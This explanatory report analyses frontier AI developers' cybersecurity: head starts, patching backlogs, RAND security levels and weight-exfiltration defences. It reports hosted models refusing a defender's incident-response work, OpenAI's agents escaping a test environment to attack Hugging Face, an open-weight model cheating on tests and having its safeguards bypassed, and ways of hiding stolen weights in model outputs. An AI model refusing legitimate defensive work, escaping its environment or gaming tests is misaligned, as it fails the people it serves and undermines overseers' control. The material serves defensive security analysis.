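An outsider who broke into an evaluation environment would find computing power and an unreleased model there, with safeguards missing, and so might not have to wait for cheaper or better models. A developer that secures the environment only against the model inside it would leave these advantages to any outsider who got in.

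## Whether the same models help the developer defend itself

A developer's staff would usually start using an unreleased model weeks or months before an intruder could, so the developer has a chance to search its own systems for weaknesses first. OpenAI made a similar argument on 21 July, when it disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. It said that models with strong cyber skills could help security teams find weaknesses before attackers do and repair them at machine speed, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

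### The developer's advantages

A developer can give a model its source code, its settings and a list of its accounts, while an attacker must work out from outside what the developer runs.

Companies that searched their own software with Claude Mythos Preview found many bugs. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000, 400 of them serious. Its team considered the false alarm rate better than that of human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model. Anyone can read Firefox's code, so an attacker with Mythos Preview might have found the same flaws. AI developers keep much of their code private, which gives them a larger advantage over attackers.

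A developer can also search code before anyone can attack it. Many of Anthropic's partners use Mythos Preview to check code before release, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic has also promised to scan any open-source package it adopts.

A developer that sells a model can see some attackers using it. Anthropic's *Security* lists a September 2026 report on malicious operations that the company found and disrupted on Claude over eight months. This visibility helps only against attackers who use the developer's own model, and Hacktron's researchers used a competitor's.

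Most public information about developers' searches of their own systems comes from the developers themselves. In November, Anthropic said it had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Only Anthropic can confirm that number. EconoTimes doesn't report how serious the issues were, how many remain or how many were found by AI, so the figure doesn't show how much of the clean-up is done.

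### How long the head start lasts

A developer's head start is the time between the day it has a model internally and the day attackers have an equal one. Mythos Preview provides a dated example:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since internal use began |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic makes an early version available to its own staff | 0 |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model and restricts it to selected organisations | 42 |
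| 14 August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 but holds back the weights | 171 |
| About 28 August | Z.ai releases the weights | 185 |

Anthropic planned no general release for Mythos Preview, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026). Z.ai, a Chinese developer also known as Zhipu AI, delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. It let selected security partners use the model in the meantime. It then released the weights under a licence that lets almost anyone use them, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

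Based on these dates, Anthropic had a head start of about six months. The organisations that received Mythos Preview on 7 April had 143 days, just under five months. Companies outside the programme had no time with the model.

The example assumes that GLM-5.3 is as capable as Mythos Preview, which is debatable. Writing for Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) say in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived". In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100% of the time. Anthropic has a commercial interest in calling a free competitor dangerous, but GLM-5.3 also achieved the strongest result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that it still completed only three of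 Irregular's 13 attack scenarios. If GLM-5.3 was less capable than Mythos Preview, the head start was longer than 185 days.

Broader comparisons give similar figures. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3's score on an index of cyber ability to estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity (Lee and Barry, 2026, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months for two earlier open-weight models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI counts from a closed model's release, so its figure excludes the time when only the developer had the model. Adding the six weeks that Anthropic had Mythos Preview to itself gives the developer a head start of roughly five and a half to eight and a half months.

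But attackers don't always have to wait for open weights. Outsiders got access to Mythos Preview through a supplier in April, the month Anthropic announced it. Hacktron's researchers attacked OpenAI with Claude Opus 5 as soon as Anthropic released it, so OpenAI's protection against people with a Claude account depended partly on when Anthropic released its models.

Each stronger model also gives its developer a new head start on attackers. OpenAI, for instance, can now search its systems again with GPT-6.2 Astra, which may find vulnerabilities that GPT-5.6 Sol missed.

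### What a developer can repair in that time

Six months is more than enough time to fix most flaws in a developer's own systems. OpenAI closed its part of Hacktron's route about 14 hours after the first report. Companies using Anthropic's code-scanning product together patched more than 2,100 flaws in the three weeks after its launch. Anthropic attributes this speed largely to the companies fixing their own code.

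Repairs take longer when volunteers maintain the software. Anthropic reported in May that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took an average of two weeks to patch. At that pace, a team that repaired one flaw at a time could fix about 13 in 185 days. But the two-week average leaves out the slowest cases if it covers only patched flaws. By 22 May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them (14%).

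The software industry's customary deadlines also use up much of the head start. Someone who finds a flaw usually gives the maintainers 90 days to fix it before publishing the details. A flaw reported after 30 May could therefore still have been unfixed, and within its deadline, when Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights. In January 2027, Anthropic plans to shorten the period to 30 days for serious flaws.

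In later counts, repair still appears to lag behind discovery. EconoTimes reports that by the end of November maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 flaws in Anthropic's disclosure programme, or about 12%. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower rate, with 217 of 37,966 findings marked as fixed. Anthropic had published only 7,349 of those findings, which helps explain the difference. VulnCheck found that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September but recorded only 15 more fixes. VulnCheck's figures may miss some repairs, because maintainers sometimes patch a flaw without announcing it.

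There are too few people to confirm each flaw, write a repair and check that it breaks nothing else. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were short of time, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly. AI models can write patches too, but Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that experts still consider repair the bottleneck.

This backlog matters to AI developers because they run the same software. Anthropic says the open-source projects it scanned support much of its own infrastructure. Because the code is open, a developer that needs a fix quickly can repair its own copy, but it then has to keep that copy up to date itself.

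Publishing a fix can help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the fixes. A developer therefore has to install updates quickly as well as find flaws early.

### What a search can miss

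A developer can repair everything its model finds and still have weaknesses that the model missed. If one search finds any given weakness with probability q, the chance that k independent searches all miss it is

(1 − q)^k

With 1,000 weaknesses and q at 80%, one search leaves about 200 and three searches leave about eight. An attacker who searched equally well would almost certainly find at least one of those eight. An attacker working from outside, with only a 10% chance of finding each, would still have a 57% chance of finding at least one. The developer's knowledge of its own systems helps, but perhaps not enough.

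A model may overlook the same kind of weakness every time it searches, so repeated searches may help the developer less than independent ones would. An attacker with an equal model may overlook those weaknesses too, but that protection ends when a stronger model comes out. Mozilla's results suggest how much a stronger model can add, although the two searches covered different versions of Firefox. A developer gets the most from its head start if it searches again as soon as it has a new model, before attackers can do the same.

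Suppliers' systems are harder to search because the developer needs permission. Anthropic traced the incidents at Irregular to a wrong setting in the supplier's test environment, which a search of Anthropic's own systems would not have found. A developer can write a right to test into its contracts, or it can require suppliers to run the searches themselves, though it would then have to trust them to fix what they find.

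### Early access for defenders

A developer can help protect systems it can't search by giving their owners the model. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, whose first partners included Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Much of the AI industry uses these companies' cloud services, software and chips, so repairs they make can also protect Anthropic and its competitors.

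Within about a month, some 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations, including some in power, water and healthcare, and required each to meet its security standards before getting access. In August, it offered companies' security teams code scanning with a newer model, Mythos 5, with mandatory human review, according to *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 for Security Audits* (Mboizi, 2026). *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported that the programme had verified at least 129,000 flaws by October.

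Outsiders can't confirm the 129,000, but they have checked some of the open-source findings. By May, six independent security firms, with Anthropic handling a few cases, had assessed 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview rated as serious. They judged 90.6% to be real and 62.4% to be serious. But according to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. One project is a small sample, and a maintainer may apply a stricter standard than a security firm. VulnCheck isn't disinterested either, because it sells information about vulnerabilities.

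OpenAI has a similar programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. It gives vetted defenders of critical infrastructure GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model that refuses fewer requests than the standard version. The Decoder reports that this model performed about as well as Mythos in tests of cyberattacks.

Critics doubt that restricting a model achieves much. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued in June that developers could no longer keep such abilities from malicious users. Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights nine weeks later. Anthropic had also expected competitors to catch up, predicting on 2 June that many would have models like Mythos in six to 12 months, but it later judged that the first open-weight one had taken less than three months.

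Uren's argument is strong against the hope of keeping these abilities from attackers permanently, but weaker against Glasswing, which Anthropic presented as a way to gain time. A better test of Glasswing is how much its partners repaired in that time, but there is no complete public count. Mozilla's 271 repairs, which Anthropic lists among outside testers' results rather than partners', show only that early access can lead to many.

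### Bug bounties

Bug bounties bring in people who may approach a system differently from the developer's engineers. Hacktron's attack on OpenAI, for example, began on a forum that the company's bounty rules excluded. An in-house search limited to OpenAI's own servers could also have missed the forum.

AI makes it easier to look for flaws, but also to send bad reports, as open-source maintainers have discovered. Staff read two reports for every real flaw if half the reports are wrong, and 20 if 95% are wrong. A company can have a model sort the reports, but whenever the model dismisses a real one, a flaw that an outsider already knows about stays unfixed.

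### When a model refuses to help a defender

Defenders sometimes need a model to analyze material that attackers use, but the model can refuse. This happened to Hugging Face in July, when it tried to reconstruct the attack by OpenAI's agents. Its staff had to submit large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code for analysis, but the hosted models, which run on their providers' machines, blocked the requests. Fortune (2026) identifies them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which "refused a large part of that work".

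The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, Z.ai's earlier open-weight model, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. Running it there also kept the attackers' data, and the stolen credentials in it, inside the company. The SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, considered the refusals a more important lesson than the break-in.

The openness that helped Hugging Face can also help an attacker. The safety nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

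Providers block such requests because they often can't tell from the text alone who is asking. A list of attack commands can help an investigator trace an intrusion or help a criminal repeat it. Anthropic says this makes it very hard to build safeguards that are both strong and precise. If one request in 100 came from an attacker, a filter that blocked all 100 would turn away 99 defenders to stop one attacker. A provider might still accept that if a successful attack did more harm than 99 delayed investigations. But the filter does much less good if the attacker can do what Hugging Face did and switch to an open-weight model.

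Verified-access schemes try to solve the problem by checking the user's identity. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets security professionals work without some of the usual safeguards. In October, Anthropic merged it with Glasswing into a scheme with three levels of access. OpenAI describes its scheme as a framework based on identity and trust, and the scheme still restricts requests that could cause real harm.

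Anthropic had started its programme by May, but its models still refused Hugging Face's requests about two months later. A company under attack can't wait for approval, and an intruder who steals a verified account gets a model with fewer safeguards. Hugging Face advises defenders to prepare before an attack by choosing and testing a capable model that they can run themselves. It doesn't regard its experience as an argument against safeguards on hosted models. A frontier developer can turn off the filters on its own models, so refusals mostly affect its suppliers, its customers and any company that its models attack.

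## Security levels and what they cover

RAND designed its security levels, SL1 to SL5, to describe which attackers a developer can keep out. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues, but that number doesn't show which attackers it can now stop. For the 2024 report that introduced the levels, Nevo and colleagues interviewed about 30 experts, including security staff at frontier developers. They listed 38 ways to steal model weights, estimated which attackers could use each one, and worked out what a developer would need to stop those attackers.

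### The five levels

Each level corresponds to a class of attacker, which RAND defines mainly by the people, time and money the attacker has. The table pairs these classes, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues restate them, with a few of the measures that Nevo and colleagues list. Each level also includes the measures of the levels before it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's resources | Examples of added measures |
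|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, regular updates, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews, a bug bounty |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | Restricted software for reaching the weights, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of defence |
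| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | Weights on a network with no outside connection, eight layers |

A system can meet a security level without stopping every attack that level covers. At SL1 to SL4, the system "can likely thwart" those attacks, and at SL5, someone "could plausibly" claim that it stops most of them.

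Each added layer lowers an attacker's chance of getting through. If the attacker has a 50% chance of getting past each layer, and the layers are independent, the chance of getting past two is 25%. With four layers it falls to about 6%, and with eight to 0.4%. But if one credential opens every layer, eight layers protect no better than one. This is a practical concern because the secrets that OpenAI's agents read in July included credentials for the company's security monitoring.

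The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, which consist mostly of ordinary good practice, but disagreed much more about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Some insisted that a developer must limit access to the weights to people numbering in the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable. A claim to have reached SL2 is therefore easier to judge than a claim to have reached SL4.

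Developers don't publish their security levels, but a speaker in FAR.AI's *Security: Datacenter & Model Weight* guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, and that perhaps a few were starting on SL4.

### Why limits on outgoing data protect weights

Weights are easier to guard than most secrets because a thief has to move so much data out of the developer's network. The weights of a frontier model can fill terabytes. But a developer that sells access to a model sends out a lot of data every day, and an attacker who controlled one of its servers could hide pieces of the weights in the model's answers.

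Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, propose a defence that could help a developer move from SL3 to SL4. A separate, trusted server checks whether the model would plausibly have produced the answers that customers receive. This leaves an attacker little room to hide anything. If W is the size of the weights, b the amount of data that leaves each day, and r the share of it that an attacker can use unnoticed, the theft takes

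T = W / (b × r)

If a model's weights take up 1,000 gigabytes and its traffic totals 1,000 gigabytes a day, an attacker who could use all the traffic would need one day to steal the weights. Rinberg and colleagues got r, the share of traffic an attacker can use, below 0.5% on one model, so the theft would take more than 200 days. They tested open-weight models with up to 30 billion parameters, far smaller than the largest commercial ones, so the figure for a frontier model could differ.

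Delaying the theft of a model by 200 days would help a lot. Only 185 days passed between Anthropic's first internal use of Claude Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. If the two models are as close in hacking ability as Anthropic believes, a thief who started on the first day and was delayed by 200 days would have got a similarly capable model sooner by waiting for GLM-5.3, which is free.

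The same limit would give source code almost no protection. The leaked code of Claude Code ran to about 500,000 lines, or roughly 20 megabytes at 40 characters a line. An attacker who could smuggle out 5 gigabytes a day (0.5% of 1,000 gigabytes) could take it in about six minutes.

### The SL5 Standard

Nevo and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes what developers would have to start building now to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029. This preliminary draft comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that worked with security engineers from frontier developers. It focuses on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and specialised chips.

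The draft puts the weights in enclaves, each an isolated group of machines at a single site. The enclaves are part of a larger network that has no connection to the outside world. A physical limit on outgoing data would keep the weights from leaving quickly even if every other defence failed, and anything too big for that limit has to travel on encrypted storage devices. The machines in an enclave run only software that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed. AI models run experiments elsewhere on the network, away from the weights.

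This design suits training and internal use, but not a model that customers reach over the internet. Thiergart and colleagues are thinking mainly of a developer that has almost automated its own research, and they expect such a company to get more and more of its models' value from internal use.

They leave three large questions open. The first is whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without the government's help. The second is whether anyone can reliably detect material that an attacker has planted in training data, since the best current methods fail against sophisticated attackers. The third is whether encrypted links between distant sites could withstand attacks by the most capable states. If they couldn't, developers would have to carry large amounts of data between sites by hand, which might make it impossible to train one model in several places.

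Even if a system runs only authorised software, an attacker may be able to combine several permitted operations into one that leaks data. Thiergart and colleagues say that current systems lack a way to prevent this.

The draft treats a misaligned model as a kind of insider threat, but it doesn't yet include measures aimed specifically at one. OpenAI's experience in July suggests that developers need them well before 2028. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), experts ranked the study of AI models that attack the systems they run on as the field's fifth most cost-effective priority. Several of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers and could profit from the paper's recommendations.

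### What a high level would leave exposed

RAND chose to rate the protection of weights because Nevo and colleagues considered weights both especially valuable and easier to protect than source code and training data, though they acknowledge that those matter too. When they rated attacks, they counted a break-in as a success only if it brought the attacker closer to the weights. Taking over a random company device with no useful permissions counted as a failure.

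Their lists of measures are broader than this goal. For example, SL2 calls for reviews of suppliers' security, and SL3 calls for a supply chain about as secure as the developer itself. A developer that claims "SL4" could therefore mean that leading state groups probably couldn't steal its weights. That could be true even if its website had many vulnerabilities, as long as attackers couldn't use them to reach the weights. The developer could also mean that it had put every listed measure in place, in which case its website would be less likely to be insecure.

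The leaked announcement of Claude Mythos shows how much these meanings differ. The draft contained nothing that would help anyone steal the model, so exposing it did not make the weights less secure. Yet the SL2 list includes monitoring system settings and training staff about configuration errors. Either might have prevented the leak if Anthropic had applied it to its blog's publishing system, but a security team that starts from the weights and works outwards would probably reach that system last.

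RAND's 2026 study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues defines five "insight security levels", which match the same five classes of attacker but protect techniques and know-how. It adds six ways of stealing these that the earlier report did not cover, including looking over someone's shoulder and drawing an employee into conversation. The main defence is to divide knowledge so that few people have all of it. At the second level, a company shares sensitive research only with teams that need it. At the fifth, nobody works in more than one of the most secret compartments.

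The Claude Code leak would count on this second scale, because the definition of a method worth protecting explicitly includes harnesses. The Mythos draft mostly would not, because it revealed what a model could do and when Anthropic planned to release it, rather than how to build one. The insight levels therefore fill part of the gap, but neither scale covers a company's plans.

A developer can also choose different levels for weights and methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company at level 4 for weights and level 2 for methods. If that company told the public only that it had reached "level 4", it would leave out the lower level for its methods.

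### An employee's account that reaches internal code

Hacktron's attack on OpenAI is harder to match to a security level. The researchers got from a public forum into an employee's account, and from there into a code repository. Nobody has reported that they came near the weights. But a repository can hold the code that runs the servers where weights are stored, so the same access might have been a step towards stealing them. The researchers stopped before anyone could find out. If the repository also held OpenAI's "algorithmic secrets", as the Wall Street Journal's sources said, the attack reached what the insight levels are supposed to protect.

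The case also shows that a developer can have the listed measures in place and still be vulnerable. Single sign-on is an SL1 measure and a bug bounty is an SL2 measure. OpenAI had both, but the researchers exploited a flaw in its single sign-on system, and the bounty excluded the forum where they started.

Stolen accounts also make the line between SL2 and SL3 less clear. SL2 assumes an attacker with no access to the company, and Nevo and colleagues warn that insiders are one of the biggest risks to an SL2 system. An outsider who takes over an employee's account gets some of an insider's access without being hired or recruiting anyone. A developer concerned only with SL2 attackers may therefore need some SL3 measures, because these also work against intruders who pose as staff.

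To protect methods, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would ban coding assistants that do not run locally at their fourth security level. They warn that assistants with broad access to a company's code could reveal material to people who have no right to see it. An AI developer that followed this advice could not let its researchers use its own coding agent in the form it sells to customers.

### Whether the attacker classes still hold

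RAND's classes describe attacks by what a given number of people could do in a given time. AI agents make that measure less reliable because they do some of the work. If "several weeks" means 20 working days and "several months" means 60, the lone professional in the SL2 class has 20 person-days of labour and the ten-person gang in the SL3 class has 600, 30 times as much.

Anthropic's account of the 2025 spying campaign suggests that agents can fill a gap of this size. In its example, Claude worked about 24 to 30 times as long as the operator, assuming the shortest times are paired with each other and the longest with each other. This estimate makes it plausible that one capable person can now do much of what once took a gang, although an hour of Claude's work isn't necessarily worth an hour of a professional's.

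GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's hardened cyber range cost $168, well within the budget of RAND's amateur attackers, though a real company with people watching for intruders would be harder to attack. Hacktron's attack on OpenAI was closer to the SL2 class than the SL3 class in time and money, leaving aside the team's skill and preparation.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, sorts models into three tiers of hacking ability. A model in the second tier gives "substantial capability uplift to small organizations", for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

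There are two ways to keep using RAND's scale. One is to treat each class as a fixed amount of ability. An SL3 system would still stop the same attacks as in 2024, but many more people could mount them. The other is to treat each class as a fixed amount of labour and money, in which case a developer needs stronger defences every year to stay at the same level. A developer that promises "SL2" without saying which it means could keep the promise under the first reading and break it under the second. Nevo and colleagues expected to correct their lists over time, so a promise would be clearer if it included a date as well as a level.

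More attackers make a successful attack more likely, even if none of them becomes more skilled. If a system stops 95% of the attempts it is built to stop, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40% with ten attempts and 99% with 100.

The highest classes should hold up better, because attackers in them rely on more than labour. A state can intercept communications, protect its hackers from prosecution and place people inside a company. An AI agent gives a small group none of these abilities, but it may help the group find new software flaws, which used to be an advantage of large state operations.

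The classes at the bottom of the scale never separated attackers very well. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judged that even amateurs could exploit exposed credentials and wrong settings.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI promise

Anthropic and OpenAI, whose systems appear in most of the incidents described so far, both promise stronger security as their models become more capable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. OpenAI divides its promises between the governance framework, which it wrote to meet legal requirements, and its *Preparedness Framework*, a voluntary policy from 2025. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis of that policy, identifies which abilities trigger security controls.

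| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities that trigger stronger security | Helping to make chemical or biological weapons; automating AI research | "High" ability in biology and chemistry, hacking, or improving AI; "Critical" ability also requires safeguards during development |
| Level or attacker named | Company plan: Anthropic's own ASL-3 standard. Industry recommendation: roughly RAND's SL4 for new kinds of weapon and automated research | No attacker or RAND level in the governance framework |
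| Attackers excluded | Sophisticated insiders and insiders compromised by a state, under the ASL-3 standard as revised in May 2025 | No group named |
| Peripheral systems | No mention of websites or forums; controls on outside software among the industry recommendations | Customer data, training data, networks and devices included; no mention of websites or forums |

ASL-3 is a set of safeguards that Anthropic defined for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The industry recommendations include SL4, which sounds stronger, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following them on its own. Its own plan for automated research is to do ambitious security research, monitor its staff and models more widely, and publish reports. None of the thresholds in Anthropic's policy concerns hacking ability, so a model like Mythos does not trigger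 stronger security just because it is good at breaking into computers.

OpenAI has a threshold for hacking but says less about which attackers its security should stop. Its governance framework lists encryption, access controls, staff screening, outside tests and common security certificates, but this list doesn't show which attackers the company can withstand. According to the framework, models run in closed environments with outgoing connections restricted by default. OpenAI published the framework on 28 May 2026, about six weeks before its agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face.

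### How the promises have changed

Anthropic has loosened its security promises at least three times. One change came in October 2024, when it dropped a commitment to protect models under its lower ASL-2 standard against distillation and other large-scale attacks, because it did not consider those models dangerous enough. Another came in May 2025, when it widened the group of insiders that the ASL-3 standard does not promise to protect against. That group had previously included only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

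In 2025, Anthropic reasoned that the main danger came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought a jailbreak was more likely to cause this than a theft, and few employees could steal the weights anyway. This argument is reasonable for biological weapons but less convincing for a model that can hack, because a single buyer could do a great deal of damage with stolen weights.

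The largest change came in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safety and security measures. Version 3.0 replaced this commitment with the separate company plan and industry recommendations. Anthropic argued that the world might end up less safe if it paused while less careful developers carried on. It still promises to delay development in some situations, such as when it has a clear lead or all its leading competitors have strong safeguards.

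The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, is less critical in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep, but worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

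Anthropic's argument is stronger for pauses than for security. A developer that pauses alone may lose its position to a rival, but one that protects its weights and methods keeps them from that rival. Competition therefore gives a company reasons to protect itself, though it also gives it reasons to skimp on security, because strong security costs money and slows researchers down.

Some of the changes since February have tightened the policy. Anthropic now has to publish reports on its models' risks every three to six months and set public goals for improving security. In July it stopped promising all regular staff access to the complete reports, partly because some material was too sensitive to share so widely. At least 200 employees still receive them. This is a small example of the compartmentalization that RAND recommends for methods.

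OpenAI's recent changes have mostly tightened security. OpenAI says it added security controls in June 2025 as its models approached the High threshold for biology. The Preparedness Framework did not specify what a model at the Critical threshold would require, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. This became pressing in August 2026, when OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that its upcoming Astra model might reach that threshold for hacking.

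eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI responded by tightening network access and permissions across its research systems. It also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning and began preparing another version of the framework. Those research systems include the kind of test environment from which its agents had escaped a month earlier.

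## Whether a developer's security should match the capabilities it warns about

On 27 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats* (Crellin, 2026) also lists Google as a signatory. OpenAI had published its technical report on the Hugging Face attack the day before the warning.

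OpenAI's open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, asks every organisation to raise its security standards as urgently as it would respond to an incident. It asks frontier developers to give defenders access to models, money, training and practical help, but doesn't mention securing the developers' own weights or code. This may be because the signatories were thinking mainly of hospitals, water plants and other essential services. The request to every organisation also covers the developers who signed, but the letter doesn't specify how far they should raise their standards.

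### The argument

One answer is that a developer should be able to withstand the attacks it warns about. The argument has four premises:

1. Developers say that their models can carry out serious cyberattacks.
2. Attackers have those models, or will soon have equally capable ones.
3. Frontier developers are prime targets.
4. Defences designed for weaker attackers will then fail.

Developers should therefore reach the security level that their own warnings imply.

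Much of the support for these premises comes from the developers. Michael Dalton of OpenAI told the Black Hat conference in August that fully automated attacks "are real now", according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026). Brockman writes that open-weight models are only a few months behind the frontier in hacking ability. RAND's Nevo and colleagues call the weights a developer's "crown jewels", which explains why someone would want to steal them. So far, though, there is little public evidence of criminals using AI to target a frontier developer. The fourth premise is nearly true by definition, because SL3 was not designed to stop the state groups in the SL4 class, and AI may let more attackers match those groups' abilities.

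The conclusion also depends on the principle that security should rise with capability, which developers have largely accepted. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that the policies of a dozen companies commonly include both capability thresholds and measures to protect model weights. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework goes further. If a model reaches the Critical level, the company promises to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls (Fortune, 2026).

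### Two meanings of "match"

Matching security to capabilities could mean having defences that withstand attackers who use a model as good as the developer's own, or having defences in proportion to the damage a thief could do with the stolen model.

The strictness of the rules for handling a dangerous virus depends on the harm it would do outside the laboratory, regardless of how skilled local burglars are. Gold, in *What went wrong*, points out that biologists work under strict regulations to prevent leaks, while no such rules exist for AI agents.

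A simple calculation shows how the two meanings fit together. Let p be the chance that someone steals the model in a given year, H the extra damage the theft would cause, and R the average yearly loss that society will tolerate. The developer then needs

p × H ≤ R

With made-up numbers, if R is $10 million and H is $1 billion, p can be as high as 1%. If H is $100 billion, the limit falls to 0.01%. The limit depends on the harm, and the attackers determine how hard it is to meet. To keep p at 1% against ten independent attempts a year, the developer must hold each attempt's chance of success to about 0.1%, or to about 0.01% against 100 attempts.

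The two meanings can require different levels of security, and for different systems:

| Situation | To match the attacker | To match the harm |
|---|---|---|
| A model is very good at hacking and no outsider has an equal | Little change yet | Very strong protection for the weights |
| An equally good open-weight model comes out | Stronger protection for every system that attackers can reach | Weaker protection for the weights than before |
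| A model could help make biological weapons but is poor at hacking | No change | Very strong protection for the weights |

The second row describes August 2026, if GLM-5.3 is as close to Claude Mythos Preview as Anthropic believes. H includes only the damage that a thief couldn't do with models already available, so the release of GLM-5.3's weights made Mythos Preview less worth stealing for its hacking ability. The release also gave a better tool to anyone who wanted to attack Anthropic's website or its suppliers.

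Anthropic's scaling policy mostly matches security to the harm a model could cause, though it adds that the right level of security depends on the strongest plausible attackers. Because the policy has no capability threshold for hacking, it doesn't require Anthropic to strengthen its defences when attackers get better models.

### Whether the warnings are marketing

Some observers see the developers' disclosures as fear-based marketing, according to The Decoder. Others suspect that a company about to miss its revenue targets would find safety a convenient excuse for delay. Those who give the warnings also sell defenses against the threat. For example, Tech.co's *OpenAI Leader* reports that Chris Lehane of OpenAI, which sells advanced models, said companies would need "really superior models" to fend off attackers using open-source ones.

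Sceptics also question what the Hugging Face attack proved. One expert quoted in WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* argued that the model had only followed its prompt, which called for complex attacks. But a criminal would give a model similar instructions, so this argument eases concerns about rogue AI more than concerns about criminal use. In the same report, Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, called the attack the most autonomous use of a language model for hacking seen so far.

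Some of the best evidence comes from outside the developers, whose commercial motive is a good reason to discount their word. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in before OpenAI did, and AISI ran the tests on its hardened range. The Decoder itself believes that the companies are under financial pressure and that the risks are real.

The sceptic's underlying claim is that the models are less dangerous than advertised, and tests can check that. Arguing that developers must either act on their warnings or withdraw them would show that a developer is inconsistent, but it wouldn't persuade the sceptic, who would be happy to see the warnings withdrawn.

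### Whether attackers have reached anything that matters

Developers often respond to an incident by listing what it did not affect, as Anthropic did after the Mythos leak and OpenAI did after malware infected its employees' devices. No frontier developer is known to have lost its weights in these incidents. If attackers have not breached the most important systems, the premise that current defences will fail looks weaker.

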